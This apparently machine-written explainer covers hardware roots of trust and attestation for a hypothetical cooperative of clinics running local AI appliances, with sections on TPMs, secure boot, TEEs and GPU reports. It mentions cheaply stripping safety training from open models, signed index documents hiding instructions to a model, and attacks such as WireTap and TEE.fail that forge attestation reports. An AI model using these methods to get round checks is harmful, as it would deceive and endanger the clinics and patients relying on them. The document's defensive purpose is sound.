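# Hardware roots of trust and attestation refresh for networks of locally hosted AI appliances

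## What a network of local AI appliances has to prove

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer that everyone has to trust without checking, because every other security check on the machine starts from it. It is usually a small security chip or an isolated part of the processor. Attestation is a machine's signed report of its own state, which another party checks before relying on the machine. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as providing evidence that a remote system deserves trust for some sensitive interaction. The report describes the machine at one moment, and somebody may update or tamper with the machine a minute later. Attestation refresh means asking for new reports often enough that nobody relies on an outdated one for long.

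Cloud companies use these tools in data centres that they guard themselves. An AI appliance, by contrast, is a self-contained computer that runs an AI model on its owner's premises, such as in a clinic's back office or a household cupboard. Appliances form a collective deployment when several owners link them and rely on one another's machines.

*AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of local AI, puts privacy first among the reasons for hosting AI locally, especially in health care, where researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports. It also cites independence from cloud providers, which can raise their prices, restrict access or shut a service down.

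With cloud AI, outside companies own and attest the hardware, the platform and the model. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* explains that when the model moves onto the customer's own machines, the customer has to establish that the whole stack is trustworthy before releasing data or keys to it. It assumes a single customer who runs everything, whereas a collective deployment has many owners, each of whom depends on machines they have never seen.

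### An invented example: forty clinics

Suppose that forty independent clinics form a cooperative. Each clinic buys one appliance, and all forty run the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. Each appliance stores its own clinic's patient records. The clinics also share an index of treatment guidelines, drug tables and referral rules, which the model searches before it answers. When the appliance at clinic 9 can't keep up, it passes some of its queries to an idle one at clinic 23. Some of those queries contain details about clinic 9's patients.

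Clinic 9 needs two assurances about the machine at clinic 23. The first is integrity, which means the answers come from the agreed model and software, unaltered. The second is confidentiality, which means nobody at clinic 23, and nobody who has broken into its appliance, can read the queries.

An ordinary encrypted connection provides neither. It lets clinic 9 confirm that it has reached clinic 23's machine and keeps outsiders from eavesdropping. According to a 2026 draft from the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards), authenticating a peer establishes its identity on the network but gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind that identity.

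### What can go wrong

| Threat | What it means for the clinics | Integrity or confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | Clinic 23 runs a smaller or retrained model, and other clinics receive its answers | Integrity |
| Altered safety filter | Somebody edits the rules that block dangerous answers | Integrity |
| Compromised firmware | Malicious code starts before the operating system and can survive a reinstallation | Both |
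| Dishonest or careless owner | A clinic reads its neighbours' queries, or leaves a known hole unpatched | Both, confidentiality most directly |
| Stolen box | A thief gets the disk, the keys and any records they unlock | Confidentiality, and integrity if the thief reconnects the box as clinic 23 |
| Compromised update server | One malicious update reaches all forty appliances | Integrity first, then confidentiality |

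A swapped model can be hard to notice from its answers. *AI Goes Off the Grid* describes experiments in which researchers retrained older open models to remove their safety behaviour. One group did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another needed a hundred examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card. In both cases the model's general abilities and benchmark scores hardly changed. So the other thirty-nine clinics could send test questions to clinic 23 for weeks and see nothing odd, but comparing the model files would reveal the change immediately.

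The appliance's owner is an awkward adversary to plan for, because most internet security assumes that the two endpoints are honest and that the danger lies in the connection between them. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft guide for people who write attestation protocols, instead assumes an adversary at the endpoint who may have full administrator rights or physical control of the device. A clinic owner has much the same access. Carelessness can create the same vulnerabilities as malice, for instance when somebody turns off a boot protection to get an old driver working and forgets to turn it back on.

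*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), the IETF's general model of attestation, says a verifier may reasonably trust a device on the verifier's owner's premises more than one that belongs to someone else, because physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. This allowance helps little in the clinic network, because each appliance sits on the premises of only one of the forty members.

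An attacker who controls the update server can send a malicious update to all forty appliances, whereas a thief gets only one. If the same server also distributes the list of approved software, the attacker can add that update to the list, and every appliance will then pass its checks.

Attestation also can't catch faults in the agreed model, because it shows what is running but not whether it is safe or correct. If the model the clinics agreed on confuses two drugs with similar names, all forty appliances can run exactly that model and pass every check while still giving wrong answers. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the specifications for security chips, acknowledges that a software fingerprint means something only once somebody ties it to something real, such as an audit of the code. The shared index has the same weakness.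 A signature on a guideline proves where the guideline came from, but Microsoft warns that it does not show that the text is safe for an AI system to read. A document with a valid signature can still contain hidden instructions to the model.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other machine, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation gives the clinics information about a machine's trustworthiness, but they still have to decide whether to trust it.

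### Hashes, signatures and certificates

All of this rests on a few pieces of cryptography.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, whether the input is one line of text or a 100-gigabyte model. Changing a single bit of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same SHA-256 hash. A measurement is a hash that a machine records so that later changes can be detected.

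A digital signature shows who produced a message. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this message. This only helps if the checker knows whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement of who a public key belongs to, and certificates can be linked in a chain. The chip maker's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the key inside one particular chip. A clinic that trusts the chip maker's root certificate can use the chain to verify the key of a chip in a machine it has never touched.

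The certificate chain proves only that the chip is genuine. Clinic 9 also needs to know that the machine containing the chip belongs to a member of the cooperative and runs the right software.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the mainboard loads a small program called the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. Malicious code that runs early in this sequence can control everything that follows, so the sequence has two separate protections, which people often confuse.

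Secure boot blocks unapproved software. Before running a program, the firmware compares it with an allow list and a deny list of certificates and hashes. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), a program runs only if it matches the allow list and doesn't match the deny list. The factory allow list is broad enough to start most mainstream operating systems. The owner of clinic 23 could therefore boot a properly signed copy of Linux and load any model, because secure boot doesn't check model weights.

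Measured boot blocks nothing and keeps a record. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores measurements and signs reports of them. Each stage hashes the next one and hands the result to the TPM *before* launching it. The TPM never simply overwrites a stored value. It combines the old value with the new measurement:

new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)

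When the firmware measures the bootloader and the bootloader then measures the kernel, the register depends on both measurements and their order. A malicious kernel can't erase its own measurement, because it would need to find an input that returns the register to the value a legitimate kernel would have produced, and the hash function makes that infeasible. The machine also keeps an ordinary log of what it measured.

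The record is weakest at its start. The TPM depends on other code to supply its measurements, and no earlier code exists to measure the first code that runs. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay write in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* that if nobody can trust the first measurement, the whole chain is in question. The choice of root of trust therefore matters a great deal.

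Secure boot acts immediately but can't prove to an outsider that it is switched on. One of the TPM's registers records the secure boot settings, but this helps only if a verifier checks that register. The NSA warns administrators against assuming that secure boot is active merely because a machine uses TPM attestation. It also describes BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader. Infected machines still indicated that secure boot was active and enforcing, although from the bootloader onward secure boot no longer had access to its own lists. The clinics want both secure boot, to keep most bad software from starting, and measured boot, so that other members don't have to trust an appliance's own status message.

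### One exchange, step by step

Measurements stuck inside clinic 23's appliance are no use to clinic 9. Birkholz and colleagues give names to the parties that have to cooperate to get them out and judge them. The attester is the machine under examination. The verifier judges its report, and the relying party acts on the verdict. Here is how a single exchange might go:

1. Clinic 9's appliance, the relying party, wants to send a query to clinic 23 and asks the verifier for a verdict.
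2. The verifier sends clinic 23's appliance, the attester, a nonce: an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
3. The TPM in clinic 23's appliance signs the nonce together with its register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The appliance returns this signed statement (a quote) along with the log. Together they are the evidence.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the signing key up to the chip maker. The chip maker's certificate is an endorsement, and the chip maker is the endorser. The verifier also confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, so that nobody can pass off last month's quote as a new one.
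5. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log. If they differ from the signed ones, somebody has edited the log.
6. The verifier compares the log entries with the reference values, the approved measurements that a reference value provider has supplied, under a policy that the verifier's owner has written.
7. The verifier signs an attestation result and sends it to clinic 9. Clinic 9's appliance applies its own policy and either sends the query or tries another clinic.

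One machine can fill several of these roles, and for a cooperative, deciding who should fill each one is as much a political question as a technical one. For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues expect the manufacturer to serve as both endorser and reference value provider. That won't work for the clinics, because a manufacturer can endorse its chip and publish hashes for its firmware, but it doesn't know which model the forty clinics voted to run.

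The procedure has to handle what Fedorkow and colleagues call the "Lying Endpoint", a machine whose malicious software stops it from reporting that anything is wrong. That software can't forge a quote without the TPM's key. Withholding a quote doesn't help it either, because a relying party assumes by default that the attester does *not* comply. The software could still forward the challenge to an uncompromised appliance and return that machine's good report. To prevent this, the encrypted connection that carries the query has to use a key identified in the evidence.

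The last step, acting on the verifier's verdict, is easy to neglect. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation has no effect on security if the verdicts go into a log that nobody reads. In the clinic network, an appliance that fails attestation should get no keys and no queries from other members.

### Three layers of evidence

An exchange like this provides evidence only about what the appliance measures. Existing attestation mostly covers a few components, and Thomas and colleagues argue that a clever adversary can exploit such shallow reports to mislead whoever relies on them. They propose attesting in layers. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply that idea to AI. It sorts evidence into three layers and assigns a question to each.

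The platform layer checks that the hardware is genuine and its firmware is known to be good, so it should detect compromised firmware. An AI appliance usually also has a graphics processor with its own firmware, and some graphics processors can produce their own signed report. If a deployment requires that report and it fails verification, the whole machine fails attestation.

The second layer, the software image, covers what the machine has loaded: the operating system, the application and, for AI, the model with its settings. A verifier that reads only platform reports would approve an appliance with a swapped model or an altered filter, because those changes show up only in this layer. Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them at every start takes too long. Spina and colleagues propose keeping the weights under authenticated encryption instead, which detects any alteration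 as the machine decrypts them. They measure the files that hold the system prompt and the filter rules to check safety filters, and use a signed list of approved data sources for a shared index like the clinics'.

Settings need this separate treatment because a hash of the program alone would miss changes to them. Another version of the IETF draft on secure connections notes that an AI agent's choice of model, tools and prompt template can all change while the program file stays the same.

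The runtime layer checks whether the machine is still behaving as expected. Boot measurements can't show this. According to Intel's documentation, TPM measurements update only when the machine restarts, apart from some that Linux makes as it loads programs. An intruder who breaks into a running appliance therefore leaves the boot record unchanged. Fedorkow and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to show that software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started". Spina and colleagues re-examine the running system at intervals, checking the kernel's internal tables, new processes and outgoing connections. They admit that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of behaviour will not trigger an alarm. The runtime layer is the least settled of the three, and probably the one where the clinics should expect the most false alarms.

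MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wrote the framework with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. MITRE (2026) also lists the University of Kansas as a founding collaborator. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, MITRE's web page for the project, describes Fr0ntierX as the developer of a platform for protected cloud workloads and Invary as a supplier of technology that checks kernels while they run. Both companies sell something close to what the framework recommends. The work of Thomas and colleagues is not independent support for the framework, because Perry Alexander, Joshua Guttman and Paul Rowe worked on both.

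It is also a draft. Version 0.9.6 is dated May 2026, and MITRE released it for public comment in July. MITRE's companion document, *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), states that nobody has yet validated the listed defences against a working implementation. The three layers are still a useful way to organise evidence, and a group can adopt them without waiting for a final version.

The threat model fits this network only partly. The framework mainly concerns work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a workload from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. That suits clinic 9, which wants to keep its queries from clinic 23. But MITRE excludes physical attacks, such as probing a chip or disturbing its power supply, reasoning that the cloud provider's physical security deals with them. At clinic 23, the owner is in charge of physical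 security and is also one of the listed threats.

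## Choosing the hardware root of trust for each appliance

Most computers that can run a large model already contain at least one root of trust, and some contain half a dozen. These roots of trust differ in where the private signing key is stored, which parts of the machine its signature covers, and what anyone can do when someone finds a flaw. A clinic can't add most of them after purchase, so the cooperative has to decide what it needs before anyone orders an appliance.

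### The TPM as a separate chip

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the mainboard. It derives an endorsement key, which identifies that one chip, from a secret seed. The chip maker normally installs a certificate for this key at the factory. The TPM creates another key for signing quotes and can prove to a certificate authority that both keys are in the same chip.

Measurements go into platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which a PC usually has 24. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand network switches shows a typical layout. Register 0 covers the UEFI firmware, which starts the machine, and register 7 covers the certificates that secure boot relies on. Register 4 covers three programs in sequence. The firmware measures shim, a small first bootloader, then shim measures GRUB, the main bootloader, and GRUB measures the kernel.

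In symbols, the measured-boot rule is new = H(old ‖ measurement), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Leaving out a few marker entries, register 4 starts at zero and passes through three values:

1. r₁ = H(0 ‖ shim)
2. r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ GRUB)
3. r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ kernel)

The register's final value depends on the order in which programs are measured, as a toy example shows. Let H mean "multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits", and let the measurements of shim, GRUB and the kernel be 12, 35 and 58. In that order, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 19, then 91. If the kernel comes before GRUB, it goes from 0 to 12, then 42, then 29.

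Suppose a malicious kernel measures 60 instead of 58, so the register ends at 93. In the toy version, the kernel could bring the register back to 91 by adding one more measurement, 40. A real hash function rules this out. The registers return to zero only when the machine restarts, and the firmware then begins measuring again before the malicious kernel can run.

The TPM relies on other software for its measurements, so its quote covers memory, the graphics processor and the model file only if a measured program hashes them and extends a register with the result.

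TPMs have had serious flaws too. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon's TPMs generated RSA keys so predictably that an attacker could compute some private keys from the public ones. In 2019 another team recovered private keys from an STMicroelectronics chip and from Intel's firmware TPM by timing how long they took to sign. The makers issued firmware updates, but these can't repair existing weak keys, so owners of the Infineon chips also had to replace their keys. Ordinary update tools can deliver TPM firmware. StorageReview's *DGX Spark Windows Clue* shows output from a Linux firmware updater that includes the TPM among the components it manages on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer.

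### The TPM as firmware

A firmware TPM offers the same commands without the extra chip. It runs as a program on the main processor, in a protected mode that the ordinary operating system can't enter. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* explains how this works on Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and other devices outside data centres:

1. During manufacture, somebody burns a random 256-bit secret into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite afterwards.
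2. When the machine starts, early boot code combines the secret with the device's serial number to derive an identifier for that piece of silicon.
3. The next bootloader derives a TPM seed from the identifier and passes it through encrypted memory to the protected operating system.
4. On first use, that system combines the seed with the serial number and a stored random number. The result is the master seed behind the endorsement key.

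Copying clinic 23's disk to another Jetson therefore doesn't copy its identity, because the other chip has different fuses.

A buyer should check the TPM's certificate most carefully. A discrete TPM arrives with one, while a firmware TPM has none until the company that builds or deploys the device provides it. NVIDIA's sample tools include a simulated certificate authority, which the device builder has to replace with a real one. Without a certificate from an authority it recognises, a verifier can't tell whether a quote came from the device's TPM or from an imitation running on a laptop. SecEdge, which partners with NVIDIA on Jetson security, offers a firmware TPM with an online activation service. According to *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*, an announcement on NVIDIA's forum, the company's development kits can also simulate the TPM on a board whose fuses have not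 been set. This is useful for programmers, but a verifier can't rely on quotes from a simulated TPM.

Until the firmware TPM is running, the boot code can only write its measurements to a log, which the TPM takes in later. The record of these early stages is therefore only as reliable as the secure boot that keeps bad code out of them.

A firmware TPM is software, so a maker can update it along with the appliance's other software. NVIDIA and other makers build on TPM reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group. In 2023, researchers disclosed two errors in that code that let a program able to send commands to the TPM read or overwrite two bytes beyond the end of a buffer. Every maker that had copied the code had to ship its own fix.

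An update can also affect the machine's identity. A newer edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, which also covers the more powerful Jetson Thor, warns that upgrading from Jetson Linux 36.4.4 to 38.4 or later changes how the TPM generates its RSA endorsement key. The device maker then has to keep the old implementation, switch to an elliptic-curve key, or issue new certificates. If clinic 23 installed the upgrade without one of these steps, the other clinics might no longer recognise its appliance.

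### Layered device identity

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) works without a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, which specifies it, describes it as a way to give small devices a unique cryptographic identity with minimal hardware. Buyers mostly find it in components such as controllers, drives and accelerators.

DICE starts from a device secret that only the chip's unchangeable first code can read. That code hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware and computes

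secret₁ = HMAC(device secret, hash of the first firmware)

where HMAC is a hash function that takes a key. The hardware then hides the device secret until the next restart. The first firmware repeats the procedure for the second stage, deriving secret₂ from secret₁ and the second stage's hash, and it signs a certificate that names this hash. After a few stages the device has a chain of certificates describing everything that started, and a verifier can follow it back to the maker.

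Altered firmware gets a different secret, so it can't sign with the old keys. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so it requires new certificates. If a bug lets an attacker copy the secret of one stage, the attacker can forge the certificates of every later stage. Updating the flawed firmware produces a new secret, but the verifier must also start refusing the old version. An update can't fix a bug in the first code, because that code is unchangeable.

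The device secret is usually stored in fuses. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, survey an alternative that stores no secret and instead recreates it at power-up from tiny manufacturing differences between memory cells. Temperature, voltage and ageing can flip some of the bits, making the secret harder to reproduce reliably. They also warn that a device with authentic chips can still be compromised if someone swaps the parts around them. This risk applies to every root of trust considered here.

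### A secure enclave inside the main chip

A secure enclave is a small separate processor within the main chip, with its own boot code and protected memory. Apple puts one in every Mac with an Apple processor. The enclave's keys depend on an identifier that Apple fuses into the chip, which the enclave's own software can use but not read.

Macs have no TPM and don't produce a quote over boot registers. With macOS 14 or later, a Mac that an organisation has enrolled in a device-management service can instead obtain a certificate from Apple's servers. The certificate lists the serial number, the operating system version, the secure boot setting and whether the system's main protections are on. Apple issues a fresh one only about once a week. Clinic 9 could use this certificate to check that clinic 23's Mac runs a properly protected macOS. It couldn't use it to check the AI model, because Apple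 vouches only for its own system, not for files the owner adds.

Apple can update the enclave's operating system but not its boot code. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an attack on the read-only boot code of older iPhone chips. The T2 security chip in many Intel-based Macs turned out to have the same flaw, which Apple can't fix on existing machines. The newer Macs with Apple's own main processors don't have this flaw.

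### Processor TEEs

None of the hardware described so far keeps clinic 23's owner from reading clinic 9's queries. An owner with administrator rights can run the agreed software, pass every boot check and then read the running program's memory. Preventing this requires a TEE. The three main TEEs for large workloads are Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, each of which shields a whole virtual machine from the host operating system.

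The signing key belongs to the processor. When the protected virtual machine starts, trusted firmware or a security processor measures its initial contents. Spina and colleagues list what else the signed report should contain, including the firmware versions and whether anyone has enabled debugging since the machine started. Debugging can let the host read the memory that the TEE is supposed to protect. AMD derives its usual signing key from a chip secret and the firmware version, so old firmware can't sign reports as a newer version.

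The initial measurement doesn't change when the workload later loads a model. Intel's design provides four registers that software can extend like a TPM's, while AMD deployments usually add a virtual TPM inside the protected machine. Arm defines CCA but leaves chip makers to build it, so an Arm processor may not have it.

Makers can update much of this technology, and they have needed to. Google's engineers reviewed TDX with Intel and in 2023 reported ten security problems, which Intel fixed. In February 2025 Google researchers disclosed that AMD's processors used an unsuitable hash function to check updates to their microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. Anyone with administrator rights on the host could load their own microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. This attack is unlikely in a cloud, where few people have such rights, but every clinic owner has them. AMD released a fix, and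 a verifier can reject processors without it by requiring a minimum firmware version. Neither company's fixes help against attacks that tap the memory wiring.

Smaller Arm chips have an older mechanism, TrustZone, which divides the whole chip into a secure world and a normal one. It suits keys and small programs. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) note in *VECODI* that microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, far too little for a model, and that attestation identifies installed software but does not prove what the device then computes. They propose a proof of execution instead, in which the root of trust signs the program, the model and the result together. On a microcontroller board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to the running time of a small model. They assume the code in the secure world is flawless and leave out physical tampering, and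 their experiment does not show whether the method would scale to a language model.

### Why the graphics processor needs its own report

A processor's report covers the virtual machine and its firmware. The graphics processor (GPU) is a separate computer with its own memory and firmware, and the main processor can't measure either. An appliance could therefore send clinic 9 a perfect TDX report while the model runs on a GPU with old firmware and disabled protections.

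Each GPU that supports confidential computing signs its attestation report with its own key, which the GPU maker certifies. Spina and colleagues want the report to give the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether memory encryption is on. A machine with eight GPUs has to pass a separate check for each one.

Two valid reports don't necessarily belong together. The owner of clinic 23 could pair today's processor report with last month's report from a GPU that has since left the building. Spina and colleagues prevent this with a shared nonce, which might work as follows:

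1. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, c.
2. Software inside the protected virtual machine takes the public key, k, of its encrypted connection and asks the processor to sign H(k ‖ c).
3. The same software asks the GPU to sign a value that it derives from the same inputs, such as H("GPU" ‖ k ‖ c).
4. The verifier knows k and c, computes both values itself and compares them with the two reports.

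A GPU report now fails if it is old or was made for a different connection. But the nonce alone can't prove that the GPU is in the same box, because a dishonest owner could forward the nonce to a healthy GPU elsewhere and return its answer. To rule this out, the software in the protected virtual machine has to fetch the report over its own encrypted link to the GPU it will use. The verifier knows that the software does this only because the processor's report includes a measurement of that software. A GPU report therefore proves little without the processor's report.

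In release notes from August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) lists confidential computing for its Hopper data-centre GPUs, the B200, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, but not for the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition. All the listed GPUs need a host with TDX or one of AMD's SEV technologies. At the time, each protected virtual machine could use only one GPU, except in an eight-GPU Hopper system where traffic between the GPUs was unencrypted. NVIDIA also didn't yet support replacing the encryption keys during a session on Blackwell.

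According to the notes, the driver in full confidential mode blocks work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can set this flag after a successful check, but a user can also set it by hand without one, so a local check of the flag doesn't prove that the GPU passed attestation. Clinic 9 should check the signed report and ignore the ready flag.

### One machine with six roots of trust

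An attacker might also replace the firmware in components other than GPUs. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a network switch for its GB200 data-centre systems in which almost every major part has its own root of trust, and NVIDIA certifies all the keys.

| Root of trust | What its signature covers |
|---|---|
| Chip beside the management controller | The management controller's firmware |
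| Chip beside the programmable logic | The configuration of that logic |
| Chip beside the main processor | The UEFI firmware |
| Two chips, one for each switching processor | The switching processors' firmware |
| TPM | The bootloaders and some UEFI settings |

Each of the five chips guards two copies of its component's firmware and reports on both copies and its own firmware. The main processor's chip covers the UEFI program, while the TPM covers what starts after it and part of the configuration. A verifier that read only the TPM quote would miss the management controller, which can control the machine while the main processor is off.

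An outside verifier can request the five chips' signed measurements through the management controller, but not directly from the chips. The controller can't forge the measurements because it doesn't hold the keys. The requester should still supply a nonce. In one of NVIDIA's two interfaces the nonce is optional, and if it is omitted, the management controller supplies one, which gives the verifier no proof that the measurements are fresh.

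A desktop appliance has fewer parts than this switch, and its maker may not give each part a root of trust. The cooperative should ask for a list like NVIDIA's before it buys, and treat any part missing from it as unmeasured.

### What machines on sale in 2026 offer

The table covers machines that a clinic might buy. "Not documented" means the maker's published material doesn't describe the feature. The dates matter because makers can add features through firmware.

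| Machine | TPM | Measured boot | Memory encryption | GPU attestation | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | Yes, reportedly off by default | Not documented in the firmware guide | Optional, off by default | No | Oct–Nov 2025 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | Firmware TPM; certificate depends on device maker | Yes | On by default | Not documented | Encryption since Jan 2023 |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor | Firmware TPM; certificate depends on device maker | Yes | On by default | Apparently not | Sept 2025 |
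| AMD Ryzen AI Max desktops | Firmware TPM | Yes | Business (PRO) models | Not documented | 2025 |
| Apple silicon Macs | No; Secure Enclave instead | No TPM-style record | Documented for the enclave's memory only | Not documented | 2025 |
| PC with RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | Depends on mainboard | Usually, with a TPM | Depends on processor | Not listed as supported | Aug 2025 |
| TDX or SEV-SNP server with RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Depends on server | Usually, with a TPM | Yes, processor and GPU | Yes | Aug 2025 |

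The DGX Spark shows why a buyer has to check more than whether a specification sheet lists a TPM. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark UEFI User Guide* (2025) describes a firmware menu where the owner can turn the TPM on or off. A user in the forum thread *Can DGX Spark install 2nd OS?* wrote that the TPM ships turned off. Secure boot is on by default, but anyone who can open the firmware menu can switch it off, delete its keys or approve another program. Main memory encryption is off unless the owner enables it.

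NVIDIA also provides management scripts for organisations with many DGX Sparks. *DGX Spark Manageability Guide* (Stremlau, 2026) outlines one that checks the machine's boot protections, prints a short summary and stores the details on the device. It's useful for a company that trusts its own staff. In the clinic network, however, the person with administrator rights may be the adversary and could edit the script or its output, so the clinics need a TPM quote containing their own nonce.

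No small NVIDIA machine in the table protects a running model from its owner. According to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, another forum thread, the DGX Spark doesn't support confidential computing, and this limit is specific to its GB10 chip. The evidence for Jetson Thor is weaker. A reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* said that confidential computing "seems" to be for separate GPUs only. The two machines don't have the same security features, according to a reply in *Does DGX Spark support HW security fuses?*, so a buyer can't assume that what is true of one is true of the other.

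Memory encryption alone does not provide this kind of protection. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* explains that the Jetson memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, without involving the software. This hinders somebody who probes the memory chips, but not an owner who runs a program on the machine, because the controller decrypts the data for that program too. Memory encryption on the business versions of AMD's desktop chips works in much the same way. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's EPYC server processors, not these desktop chips.

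The remaining option is the server with a supported GPU. NVIDIA's datasheet for the *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) lists 96 gigabytes of memory, enough for a fairly large open model in compressed form. The card can also draw up to 600 watts, so heat and noise may be a problem in a clinic's back office.

### Open designs

Buyers have to take most of these components on faith, since the makers keep the designs secret. Two projects publish theirs.

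AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a block of circuitry and firmware that a chip maker can build into a processor, a GPU or another large chip. It holds the device secret, measures the first firmware and creates DICE certificates. Version 2 adds signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. If a processor and a GPU from different makers both contained Caliptra, a verifier could check them in nearly the same way. A clinic can't buy Caliptra as a separate part, because the chip maker has to build it in.

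OpenTitan is a complete security chip that can sit beside the main processor. Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched it with partners in 2019, and Nuvoton began making production chips in 2025, intended first for Chromebooks. An appliance maker could put one on its mainboard.

Publishing a chip's design lets outsiders look for flaws before and after the chip goes on sale. It doesn't prove that the chip in a particular appliance follows that design, and the maker still issues the certificate. The cooperative should probably prefer an open root of trust when two machines are otherwise similar, but it shouldn't wait for one.

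### A minimum specification for the forty clinics

Ordinary appliances can show which software they started, which solves much of the integrity problem. Only a machine with a processor TEE and an attested GPU can also offer hardware protection against its own owner. The cooperative doesn't need forty of these machines. Every clinic could buy an ordinary appliance for its own patients, and the cooperative could ask perhaps six of them to host a protected server for queries that leave the building.

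Every appliance that answers queries from other members should have:

- a TPM 2.0, discrete or firmware, with an endorsement certificate from an authority that the cooperative has approved
- secure boot, with a password on the firmware menu
- measured boot that covers the firmware, the bootloaders, the kernel and the secure boot settings, with a log that the verifier can read
- memory encryption, switched on
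- a written promise of firmware updates for the machine's expected life, with a way for the verifier to read the installed version

The protected servers need more:

- TDX, SEV-SNP or CCA, with debugging off and a minimum firmware version
- a GPU that signs its own report and has its confidential mode on
- software that derives both nonces from the same challenge and connection key

A brochure can't confirm this, so the cooperative should buy one machine and test it before ordering forty. It should send the machine a fresh nonce and check the quote up to the maker's certificate. It should then change the bootloader on purpose and check that the register changes. Finally, it should install the maker's next firmware update and repeat the test, since updates can alter keys and settings. StorageReview, for instance, saw a Microsoft certificate for Windows bootloaders appear in a DGX Spark's firmware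 list after an update.

The cooperative can still use machines that members already own but that fall short of the specification. If the mainboard has a socket for a discrete TPM, adding one may be enough. The owner of a Jetson without a certificate can ask the device maker to provide one or look into a third-party firmware TPM. A Mac can join with Apple's certificate as weaker evidence, provided members understand that nobody has verified its model. Until an appliance meets the ordinary specification, it should answer only its own clinic's queries, plus perhaps questions about public guidelines that a second, attested machine also answers. It can still send patient queries to the protected servers, because the sending clinic has to check the receiving machine, not the other way round. But it shouldn't be able to change the shared index, because it can't prove what it runs.

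## Protecting appliances that members physically hold

A TEE protects clinic 9's queries from any software that clinic 23's owner installs. But the owner can also switch the server off, open it and tamper with the circuit boards. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, lists what would stop a stranger from doing this in a Google data centre: armed guards, biometric locks, round-the-clock surveillance and six layers of access control. At clinic 23, the owner has the key to the server room and can work there when nobody else is around.

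Ordinary appliances are vulnerable too. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM after a few hours of physical access to a machine. The protected servers matter more, though, because other clinics send them patient data assuming the host can't read it.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, two attacks brought the cost of equipment for physically attacking TEEs below $1,000. One earlier team had put it at about $170,000, and operators of TEE networks used to argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and a large budget. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes building the attack device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

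In both attacks, the attacker observes the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. The attacker can learn to recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them without breaking the cipher.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
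| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time to extract an Intel signing key | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| What the researchers forged | SGX reports | SGX and TDX reports |

SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, shields part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap team used forged reports to obtain encryption keys from Phala and Secret, two networks that run confidential programs for blockchains. The keys let the team decrypt program data across each network. The team could also fake proofs that a machine was storing files for Crust, a storage network.

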